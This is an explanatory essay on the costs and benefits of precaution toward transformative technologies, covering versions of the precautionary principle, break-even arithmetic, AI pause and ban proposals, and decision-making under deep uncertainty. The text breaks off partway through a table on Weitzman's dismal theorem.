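# When caution about transformative technology is cheap and when it is costly

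## What makes caution cheap or costly?

Caution about a new technology means giving something up now to lower the chance of serious harm later. Governments, companies and scientists have argued about how cautious to be with nuclear power, pesticides, gene editing and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). The case for caution usually starts from the worst outcome. If a technology could do enormous damage and nobody understands it well, holding back seems wise. The history of asbestos lends this some support. Regulators long disregarded its danger to the lungs because scientists had not proved the causal link, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts, the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Many laws and treaties now contain a precautionary principle, a rule that allows or requires action against a threat before anyone has proven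 it.

The argument is hardest to assess for a transformative technology, one that could change human life as much as agriculture or industry did. Such a technology might do great good as well as great harm, so holding it back can mean losing large benefits.

Caution sometimes means giving up almost nothing. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi whose driver offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. The choice is easy because everyone in the car knows that waiting means only a five-minute delay, and few decisions about technology involve a loss that is so small and so certain.

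### Four kinds of caution

"Caution" can mean studying a risk, adding tests and safeguards while work continues, delaying the work, or forbidding it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows a government to respond to a suspected danger with anything from a research project or a recommendation to a legally binding measure. It describes a total ban as sometimes the only possible response and sometimes out of proportion to the risk.

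Developers can keep working while researchers study the risk. The studies take time and some equipment, and they reduce the danger only if someone later acts on the findings.

Tests and safeguards change how work proceeds without stopping it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legal requirements of this kind. They include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, independent testing, and outside evaluators with access like that of employees, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The line between such requirements and harsher measures is blurred, because Amodei would also let the government block a model that testers judge unsafe. For that model's developer, the test would then become a delay or a prohibition.

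Delaying a technology means pausing its development or deployment deliberately and temporarily. Proposed pauses vary widely in length. Amodei reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and he suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two academics explain their group's later proposal for a halt of perhaps ten years, under which manufacturers would switch to chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. Ten years is almost ninety times as long as six weeks, so an estimate of what a pause costs means little unless it specifies how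 long the pause lasts.

A ban has no end date. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bills to ban superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than humans in nearly every field (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes an American bill that combines a ban with a pause. The bill would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. It would also stop developers from training any system that takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new government department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Congress has not passed the bill.

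### What each measure can cost

Caution has four kinds of cost. The simplest is direct spending on salaries, laboratories, inspectors and computing time, which is also the only kind that appears in a budget.

The second is forgone benefits. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching project at the University of Texas, argues that throttling AI would lose society benefits like the help it has already given to vaccine development and protein structure prediction. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider much larger benefits, including medicine that could stop ageing from limiting human lifespan. They note that for people who care about their own survival, the appeal of any path to that technology depends on whether it arrives in time to help them. Bostrom, a philosopher, has elsewhere tried to estimate how much is lost with each period of delay.

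Delaying a technology can also prolong dangers that the technology would reduce. Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* gives an example from paper-making. Bleaching paper with chlorine produces dioxin, which the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1985 called the most potent carcinogen ever tested in laboratory animals. Suppose mills had no safe alternative, and a chemist invented an equally cheap and effective bleach whose by-products nobody had studied. A regulator who assumed the worst about the new bleach would keep the mills on chlorine for years while the studies ran, even though the unknown by-products would probably be less poisonous than dioxin. The danger that remains in such cases is called the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe if people do not use the technology. The cost of delay consists of the forgone benefits and the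 harms that continue in the meantime.

A careful developer can also lose its lead to less careful ones. Bostrom and colleagues describe a race in which developers spend less on safety research and become less willing to accept delays for installing and testing methods of control. Tomasik cites the prospect of being outpaced as a reason not to be excessively cautious, though he would rather see rivals agree on controls than race. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic has sometimes done this but says that at other times it has not. Because a pause would hurt Amodei's own company, there is reason to check his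 estimate of the harm it would do, though the concern about rivals doesn't depend on who raises it.

The four measures incur these costs in very different amounts:

| Measure | Direct expense | Forgone benefits | Other dangers left standing | Lead lost to less careful developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the risk | Researchers and equipment | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Tests and safeguards while work continues | Testers, evaluators, extra computing | Slower or weaker products | Small, while releases slip | Weeks or months, if rivals skip the tests |
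| Delaying | Enforcement, idle staff and machines | Whatever the technology would have yielded in the meantime | The background hazard for the length of the pause | Up to the length of the pause, if rivals carry on |
| Forbidding | Enforcement without an end date | All benefits, for as long as the ban holds | The background hazard for as long as the ban holds | Possibly the whole lead, if the ban does not bind rivals |

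### The break-even rule

A simple rule connects these costs with the danger. A measure pays when the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss that the catastrophe would bring, exceeds the cost of the measure. Write *p*₀ for the probability without the measure, *p*₁ for the probability with it, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost. The measure pays when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

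Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value, and a safeguard lowers its probability from 1.0% to 0.8%. That reduction of 0.2 percentage points is worth 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units, so the safeguard is justified if it costs 1 unit but not if it costs 5. To justify a cost of 5 units, it would have to lower the probability to below 0.5%, or the catastrophe would have to destroy more than 2,500 units.

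The benefit of a precautionary measure depends on how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe, as well as on the size of the catastrophe, *L*. Only the part of the 1.0% risk that the measure removes counts in its favour. If the measure leaves the probability unchanged, it has no benefit, however large *L* is.

The costs and benefits of each measure also need to be assessed separately. Suppose that each reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is worth 1 unit. Safeguards lower the risk from 1.0% to 0.8% at a cost of 1 unit, and adding a pause lowers it to 0.7% at a further cost of 1.5. Together they are worth 3 units and cost 2.5, so the package passes. But the pause adds only 1 unit of value for its cost of 1.5, so the safeguards alone would be better. An advocate can make a losing measure look good by bundling it with a better one, and an opponent can justify rejecting cheap tests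 by bundling them with an expensive ban.

When a careful company loses its lead, the income it gives up belongs in *C*, but if a reckless rival takes over and makes the catastrophe more likely, that effect belongs in *p*₁. For example, a pause might cut the risk from the careful company's work by 0.2 percentage points but add 0.3 points through the rival's. The probability of catastrophe then rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, so the pause isn't worthwhile even if *C* is zero.

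Under the rule, a small chance of a huge loss counts the same as a certain, moderate loss. Häggström multiplies a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone by the eight billion people alive and gets 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves very serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether such multiplication is valid when the probability is tiny and the loss is immense.

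### Which terms nobody knows

Analysts can use records to find the values the rule needs for an established hazard such as road traffic, but most of those values are unknown for a new technology.

The proposals for caution with the highest stakes concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The size of that loss depends partly on whether one counts only the people now alive or also the generations who would never exist. The loss is so serious largely because nobody could undo it without unacceptable sacrifice. A regulator who approves a bad drug can usually withdraw it and prevent further harm, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since people die of the background hazard during a delay.

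The odds are no clearer. Decision theorists speak of risk when they know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, of uncertainty when they know the outcomes but lack precise probabilities, and of ignorance when they cannot even list the outcomes. A new technology often leaves people in deep uncertainty, where they cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, also applies the term to disputes over which consequences to consider and how much each one matters. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel regard disagreement among experts and doubt about the model as more important, and harder to handle, than the kinds of uncertainty that probabilities can capture. AI is a case of deep uncertainty. Häggström holds that there is no reliable estimate of the chance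 that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. He judges current risk levels to be well into double-digit percentages, but concedes that others can contest this.

Even an agreed risk estimate can be misleading if it covers only one decision. Häggström warns against accepting a 2% chance of extinction separately for each new model. After 35 releases, each with that risk, humanity's chance of having survived would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

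People know still less about what a given measure achieves, and many disagreements among cautious people start there. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build and test their systems and is not a fixed probability, which implies that good safeguards can lower it a great deal. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the research group AI Futures Project, reply that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so approving models case by case could give them official approval without reducing the danger. In the rule's terms, Amodei expects tests and safeguards to produce a large *p*₀ − *p*₁, while his critics expect the difference to be close to zero.

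The last unknown is the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that early superintelligent machines would quickly build better ones, a process that they and others call an intelligence explosion. The speed of takeoff affects how useful every precaution is. If takeoff lasts decades, developers can add safeguards as problems appear, and a study that reports in three years is still useful. If it lasts a few weeks, only precautions already in place will help, and the study will arrive too late to reduce the risk.

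These gaps multiply, because the value of a measure is the loss times the fall in risk. Suppose one analyst estimates the loss at 1,000 units and the fall in risk at 0.01 percentage points, while another estimates 100,000 units and 0.2 points. The measure is then worth 0.1 units by the first analyst's estimates and 200 by the second's. If it costs 5 units, the first will consider it a waste and the second a bargain, even though both did the arithmetic correctly.

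### When "better safe than sorry" is enough

None of this ignorance matters when the cost *C* is close to zero, because almost any fall in the probability of almost any serious loss then satisfies the rule. We need to know only that the measure lowers the danger, not by how much, and "better safe than sorry" is sound advice. Many studies of risk and some simple tests come near this condition. Tomasik believes that even a slow approach to a transformative technology can be worthwhile, because if the technology works, people can enjoy it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, whereas a failure might do harm indefinitely. His reasoning assumes that a delay gives up only a tiny fraction of the total benefit, which is more plausible for someone who counts all future generations than for a patient who needs a cure this year.

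When caution has a substantial downside, the proverb no longer identifies the safe choice. Suppose one of the taxi's passengers is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. Jumping carries a 1% chance of killing four people, or 0.04 expected deaths. Waiting five minutes is still the better choice if it raises the patient's chance of dying by 1 percentage point, which adds 0.01 expected deaths. If it raises that chance by 10 points, it adds 0.10, and the driver should jump.

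## What do precautionary principles tell a decision-maker to do?

The break-even rule needs probabilities, and a regulator facing a new technology often has none. Many people defend precautionary principles as guides for this situation. The wording varies, but most of the principles include a threat of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall reduces them to one general form: if the evidence for a threat worse than *T* is stronger than *E*, the government should apply a remedy more potent than *R*. A decision-maker can't follow this until someone decides how bad *T* is, how strong *E* has to be and what *R* involves.

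### Rio and Wingspread

The most quoted wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in June 1992. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a stricter version at a meeting convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text.

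| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence | May fall short of full scientific certainty | Some links between cause and effect may remain unproven |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures against environmental damage | Precautionary measures, with no condition about cost |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

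The main effect of the Rio Declaration is that a government may not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing a cost-effective measure. It may still decline a measure that costs too much. Under the Wingspread Statement, the threat is itself a reason to act, and a company that wants to sell a pesticide has to show that it is safe, whereas previously a regulator had to show that it was harmful.

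The effect of shifting the burden of proof to a company depends on the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the company must meet some threshold short of certainty. It calls it a common misconception that the company must prove with certainty that its product is harmless, a standard no product could meet. Shifting the burden also changes who does the research, because a company that must show safety has a reason to investigate its product. If the product counted as safe until someone proved otherwise, the company might prefer not to know whether it was harmful.

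### Weak and strong versions

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) places such wordings on a continuum. A weak version holds only that a lack of decisive evidence is not a reason to refuse to regulate. A strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Intermediate versions keep exposure some margin below the level at which anyone has found harm, or require the best available safety technology for an activity unless its promoters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

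Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle and suggests that stronger evidence should prompt a stronger response. Weak evidence might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence controls. But he considers the weak principle a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything.

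The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the weak principle does more than that. He reads it as barring governments from using any decision procedure that would leave them inactive merely because they are uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis requires numerical probabilities, so on this reading a government that lacks them must decide in some other way. A regulator who cannot assign values to *p*₀ and *p*₁ may not wait until she can. This constrains how she decides, but it doesn't determine which measure she should adopt.

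### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein's objection to the strong version is that it gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk. One of his examples is a proposal to cut the arsenic allowed in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would cost more than $200 million and save between 5 and 112 lives a year. The strong version seems to require the stricter limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug private wells with worse water. The stricter limit therefore also poses a possible risk to health, so the strong version forbids both limits.

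The same happens with medicines and nuclear power. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones. A country that bans nuclear plants may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook these conflicts because they notice only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they give more weight to the harm a new product might do than to the benefit they would forgo without it. If he is right, people who reason from the worst case will tend to underestimate the harm delay can do.

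Defenders reply that Sunstein has attacked a principle few of them hold. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that the strong version shifts the burden of proof without demanding the removal of all risk or ignoring trade-offs. Randall points out that most formulations apply only to severe dangers. The version Sunstein attacks requires a risk to be minimally plausible but sets no minimum for how severe the harm must be.

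Counting only dangers above a minimum severity lets the principle give clear advice in many cases. If a new food dye might cause cancer and banning it would only make sweets less colourful, the principle favours a ban, because only allowing the dye risks severe harm. The minimum helps less with a transformative technology. Withholding a technology that could cure major diseases might lead to millions of deaths, which exceeds any reasonable minimum, so the regulator again faces severe dangers whether it allows the technology or withholds it.

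### Pascal's wager and imagined catastrophes

Some versions call for action based on the size of the threat and require hardly any evidence. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined one that he called the catastrophe principle, which says that if an activity could conceivably cause a catastrophe, the remedy should be imposed. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God even if God's existence is improbable, because the reward for belief would be infinite. The classic objection to the wager is that some other god might punish believers just as severely, which would cancel the possible reward and leave no reason to favour belief.

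The catastrophe principle has the same flaw. Someone who wants to ban a new crop because it might somehow destroy the food supply has to admit that the ban might somehow destroy it too, perhaps by leaving farmers defenceless against a future blight. A student essay, *Final paper for PHIL321*, quotes Manson's conclusion that a catastrophic effect cannot rationally compel us to impose a remedy unless we know that the remedy won't itself lead to catastrophe. Adding that condition doesn't repair the principle, because if mere conceivability counts as evidence, every remedy could lead to catastrophe and the principle never applies.

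A higher standard of evidence does help. David Resnik, another philosopher, would require a threat to be plausible, meaning that scientific arguments support it, even if it is very improbable. The threat to bees would qualify if a laboratory found that the crop's pollen kills them, but a blight that nobody has described would not. Under this standard, Manson's reversal works only where the remedy also poses a plausible threat of disaster.

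### Is the principle formally incoherent?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson went further and claimed to prove that no precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing between actions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the proof and challenges its premises. Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and non-fatal ones and assumes that the decision-maker can rank likelihoods but has no numbers for them. He then adds a weak requirement that he expects every defender of precaution to accept. It says that if one action is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the decision-maker should choose the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.

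Peterson shows that this demand contradicts three other conditions taken together. The first is that preferences form a consistent and complete ranking. The second, dominance, is that nobody should prefer an action that turns out worse in some circumstances and better in none. The third, which he calls Archimedean, is that if a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely relative to a poorer one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

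Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble that has a 25% chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Lowering the chance of +10 to 15% and raising the chance of +5 to 35% reduces the expected gain by 0.5. Moving ten percentage points of probability from −10 to −5 restores that 0.5, so the final gamble is as good as the original.

Boyer-Kassem grants that the proof is valid but rejects the Archimedean condition. He argues that calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits can't compensate for it, so a defender of precaution has no reason to accept a condition that assumes they can. He also objects that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many writers consider precaution most important when nobody can draw up such a list. Before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, no regulator would have listed ozone damage among their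 possible effects. Finally, he doesn't accept Peterson's mild demand as a fair rendering of precaution, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each action and ignores the others.

Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintains that he can answer all of Boyer-Kassem's objections. Boyer-Kassem (2017) still stands by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

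The dispute over compensation most affects how much a decision-maker must give up to be cautious. Peterson's proof does not apply to anyone who denies that ordinary benefits can ever offset a chance of catastrophe, but that person must give up any amount of ordinary benefit for the slightest non-negligible reduction in that chance. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs to avoid the charge of absolutism, and this creates new problems for their versions of it.

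### Gardiner: the least bad worst case

Decision theorists already had a rule for choosing without probabilities, called maximin, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. Suppose option A yields 7 or 6 and option B yields 15 or 5. A decision-maker following maximin would pick A, because 6 is better than 5. But if the better outcome has a probability of 99% in each case, B is worth 14.90 on average and A only 6.99.

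The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he draws from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable knowledge of the likelihoods.
2. The decision-makers care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

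The fourth condition rules out Manson's imagined catastrophes. The second fails whenever the benefits forgone through caution matter a great deal. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a ruin she couldn't bear. He thinks disagreements about climate policy are mostly about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

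The philosopher Greg Bognar considers all this unnecessary. He argues that if we give all outcomes the same probability when we know nothing about how likely they are, and then maximise expected value, we reach the same verdicts as Gardiner in his cases and can handle other cases too. The reply is that these equal probabilities are invented, and that an analyst who calculates with them will believe she knows more than she does.

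Even people who agree to be cautious can disagree about which option is the cautious one. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm the land animals that drink there. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, and scientists hold three opinions about what would happen:

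| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the decision-maker should do nothing, because the worst result of doing nothing is −12 and the worst result of adding the iron is −17. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, she compares each result with the best one possible under the same opinion, then picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adding the iron can leave her at most 5 units worse off, while doing nothing can leave her 7 units worse off, so she should add it. Hansson regards maximin as the truly precautionary rule. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives forgone benefits some weight.

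### Steel: consistency and efficiency

Steel lets the levels of threat and evidence vary from case to case. In each case, a regulator fills in the three parts under his weak principle that uncertainty is no reason for inaction against serious threats. She chooses a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as harm. Then she looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a usable rule.

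Steel requires the resulting precaution to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. For example, if a threat to 1,000 lives is enough to trigger a ban, and the ban threatens 1,000 lives on equally good evidence, the regulator cannot adopt the ban. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

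Requiring consistency directly addresses Sunstein's objection, because the regulator must apply the same test to the remedy as to the technology. The drawback is that she may have to demand stronger evidence before acting. She also chooses the safety target, and that choice can matter a great deal.

### Munthe: how much should precaution cost?

The philosopher Christian Munthe is also interested in precaution but does not arrive at a precautionary principle. In a 2011 book, he asks how much people should give up for added safety, and looks for the answer in an ethical theory of imposing risks. On his account, a decision can be responsible or irresponsible regardless of its consequences. A responsible decision is one that its maker could still defend, given what she knew at the time, if it turned out badly.

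That standard applies to restraint as well as to risk-taking. A minister who delays a promising vaccine has to justify the risks this leaves other people facing, just as one who approves an untested vaccine does. Munthe concludes that governments need a policy with the proper degree of precaution, and that no principle can replace judgement about particular cases. This view takes seriously the harm that caution can do, but it gives regulators less definite instructions than Gardiner's or Steel's.

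### The rule against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues (2014) defend a strict rule that applies only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system such as the world's food supply. They leave local harms to ordinary risk management. They argue that small chances of ruin add up, as they did in Häggström's series of AI models. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year leaves less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years. They also argue that no benefit can make up for ruin, because ruin ends all later benefits too. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power.

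Defenders of modified crops reject that application because they see no credible way for a modified plant to cause global ruin. The arithmetic is also questionable, because it leads to near-certain ruin only if the yearly chance of ruin stays roughly constant. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year as people learn to control the technology, the yearly chances add up to no more than 2%, however long the activity continues.

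The rule also works only if there is a safe alternative. Peterson once formalised a similar idea, under which a decision-maker rules out every option that has any chance of an outcome below a fixed floor. But doing without a technology may also leave some chance of ruin, for example from a pandemic that the technology could have stopped. She then has no options left and has to compare the two chances of ruin, which a flat prohibition was supposed to make unnecessary.

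### One technology, three verdicts

Imagine an engineered soil bacterium that supplies crops with nitrogen and would prevent 20,000 deaths from hunger a year in poor regions. Ecologists have described a credible way it could spread to wild soils and wreck harvests worldwide, killing up to a billion people. Nobody can say how likely this is, and the bacterium could not be recalled once farmers had released it. The government can allow its release, ban it permanently, or keep it in sealed trials for two or five years. Either length of trial would show whether the bacterium spreads.

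Under the strong version, the developers cannot release the bacterium, because they cannot show that it is safe. But a ban leaves 20,000 people a year to die, and even the shorter trial leaves 40,000 to die before it ends. The ban and the trial therefore also put health at risk, so if the government applies the strong version to its own options, it can choose none of them. If it applies the principle only to new activities, it blocks the release without counting the hunger.

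Gardiner's version doesn't apply, because the government cares a great deal about saving 20,000 lives a year and so the second condition fails. The other three conditions hold, since the likelihoods are unknown, the threat is realistic, and a billion deaths would be unacceptable. The decision therefore has to rest on something else. If the bacterium would only make fertiliser slightly cheaper in rich countries, all four conditions would hold and maximin would forbid the release. The danger is the same in both cases, and the verdict changes only because the government would give up little that it cares about by being cautious.

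Under Steel's version, the government might set a safety target of fewer than a million deaths and accept a credible mechanism as sufficient evidence. Immediate release fails the target. So does a permanent ban, since after 50 years hunger would have killed a million people whom the bacterium could have saved. Both trials meet the target, with 40,000 deaths from hunger during the two-year trial and 100,000 during the longer one, and efficiency favours the two-year trial.

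A target of 10,000 deaths would change this result, because every option would then fail. To get a consistent rule, the government would have to demand stronger evidence before counting a threat. That would exclude the global crop failure but not the deaths from hunger, which nobody doubts, so the rule would favour release. But the government would then be disregarding a serious threat because it is unproven, which Steel's own first principle forbids.

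### Precaution and artificial intelligence

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. Their argument has three steps. First, experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it is above zero. Second, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and in their view it now covers any scientifically uncertain existential risk, so a lack of proof cannot excuse inaction. Third, the right to life in human rights law obliges states to act against threats to life, and precaution extends this obligation to unproven threats.

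The second step is the most open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the principle. Sunstein cites a 1997 legal survey that found opinion divided on whether the principle binds states as customary law, and he quotes the American official John Graham, who in 2002 called a universal precautionary principle mythical, like a unicorn. The duty would also leave open how much a state must do, so a state could claim to meet it with anything from safety tests to a ban.

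The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would lead governments to ban dangerous AI. She is replying to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might prevent this. One of their answers is that people might agree to stop developing it. Vredenburgh considers whether politicians could reach such an agreement by applying the principle. She finds that what it recommends depends on how many decisions they consider at once, a problem she takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma.

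Suppose a government acts only on risks of at least 1%, and each new model adds a 0.1% chance of extinction. No single model reaches the threshold, but a hundred together carry a risk of about 9.5%. The government would approve every model if it judged each one separately, but would call for caution if it judged the whole series at the outset. Vredenburgh adds that for a single model the principle is likely to require development, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits, for example in medicine, are significant. Even a government that knows it is near the limit may see no reason to stop at this model rather than the next, because the limit is vague.

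Some dangers from AI may also build up without warning. Vredenburgh compares them to the fragility of banks before a financial crisis. For decades banks held less and less cash in reserve, and nothing prompted stricter rules as long as a bank that ran short could borrow from another. She doubts that politicians will consider the long series of decisions, given their short-term thinking about climate change. A legislature could cap the total risk from all models and make each developer account for its share, but the precautionary principle doesn't require it to choose that scope over any other.

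## Does not knowing the odds strengthen the case for caution?

Under most precautionary principles, uncertainty about a danger is not a good reason for doing nothing. Some advocates of caution go further and argue that uncertainty is a reason to do more, so we should sacrifice more to avoid a danger with unknown odds than to avoid the same danger with known odds.

Not knowing the odds gives someone who maximises expected value in a single choice no extra reason for caution. Suppose a new technology carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy 1,000 units of value. The expected loss is 10 units. If instead nobody knows the risk, and 0% and 2% seem equally likely, the expected loss is half of 0 plus half of 20, which is again 10. Removing the danger is therefore worth the same in both cases.

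Over a series of choices, unknown odds can even be better than known odds with the same average risk. If each of 35 AI releases carried a known 1% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 70% chance of surviving them all. If the risk were instead equally likely to be 0% for every release or 2% for every release, that chance would be about 75%, the average of 100% and 49%. Not knowing the odds is therefore not enough by itself to justify extra caution.

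### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike unknown odds. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds an unknown mix of red and black. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because someone who thinks it holds fewer than 50 red balls should be glad to bet on black. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and they still disagree about whether it is rational.

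In a well-known formal version, the decision-maker judges each option by the least favourable probabilities she considers possible. If she thinks a technology's risk could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, she treats it as 2%. Her expected loss is then 20 units, compared with 10 for a known risk of 1%, so she will give up 15 units to remove the danger, which she would not do if she knew the risk was 1%.

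But the same rule can count against caution. Suppose the technology would prevent an equally destructive pandemic whose probability is somewhere between 0% and 3%. She then treats holding back as a 3% risk and prefers the technology. She may also reject a safeguard because its effect is unknown. If it lowers the risk by somewhere between 0 and 0.4 percentage points, she goes by the least favourable figure, zero, and will pay nothing for it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ambiguity aversion among the possible grounds for *not* spending money on existential risk. Ambiguity aversion favours the option with the better-known odds, which may not be the cautious one.

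### Why an unknown spread makes disasters likelier

Uncertainty about how bad things will get matters even to people who don't mind ambiguity. Wagner and Zeckhauser, writing about the climate, point out that when damage rises steeply, uncertainty raises the expected damage. If damage grows with the square of warming, a certain 3°C does 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1°C or 5°C has the same average warming, but the average damage is (1 + 25)/2 = 13 units.

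Uncertainty about the spread of outcomes also makes extreme outcomes more probable. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of a result at least 6 below the centre is about 0.14%. If the standard deviation is instead equally likely to be 1 or 3, the chance is the average of almost zero (for 1) and 2.3% (for 3), which is 1.1%, about eight times as high. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the single choice, because here the uncertainty raises the best estimate of the probability.

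### The dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, turned this effect into what he called the dismal theorem. He was worried about extreme warming. From 22 published studies and an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, he estimated about a 5% chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C and about a 1% chance that it warms by more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain and said they were not hard science. His theorem concerns how such uncertainty affects a cost-benefit analysis.

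Weitzman's model compares consumption today, which he sets at 1, with consumption *c* in about two centuries, after climate damage. He works with the logarithm *y* = ln *c*, so each fall of 1 in *y* divides consumption by about 2.7. If people knew the spread of *y*, they might use a bell curve, whose extreme probabilities shrink faster than exponentially. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, *n*, so they must average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The resulting distribution has extreme probabilities that shrink only like 1/|*y*|ⁿ⁺ᵏ, where *k* represents what people knew before they had any data. Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed if its extreme probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially, as these do.

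The next ingredient is a standard utility function, *U*(*c*) = *c*¹⁻ᵑ/(1 − η), in which η measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth *c*⁻ᵑ, so with an η of 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. As *y* falls, this value grows exponentially. To find the expected value of an extra unit in the future, Weitzman multiplies its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level and adds up the results. With *n* + *k* at 10 and η at 2, the far end of the tail looks like this:

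| *y* | Consumption compared with today | Relative probability | Value of an extra unit | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/22,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.05 |
| −20 | 1/485 million | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 23,000 |
| −50 | 1/(5 × 10²¹) | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

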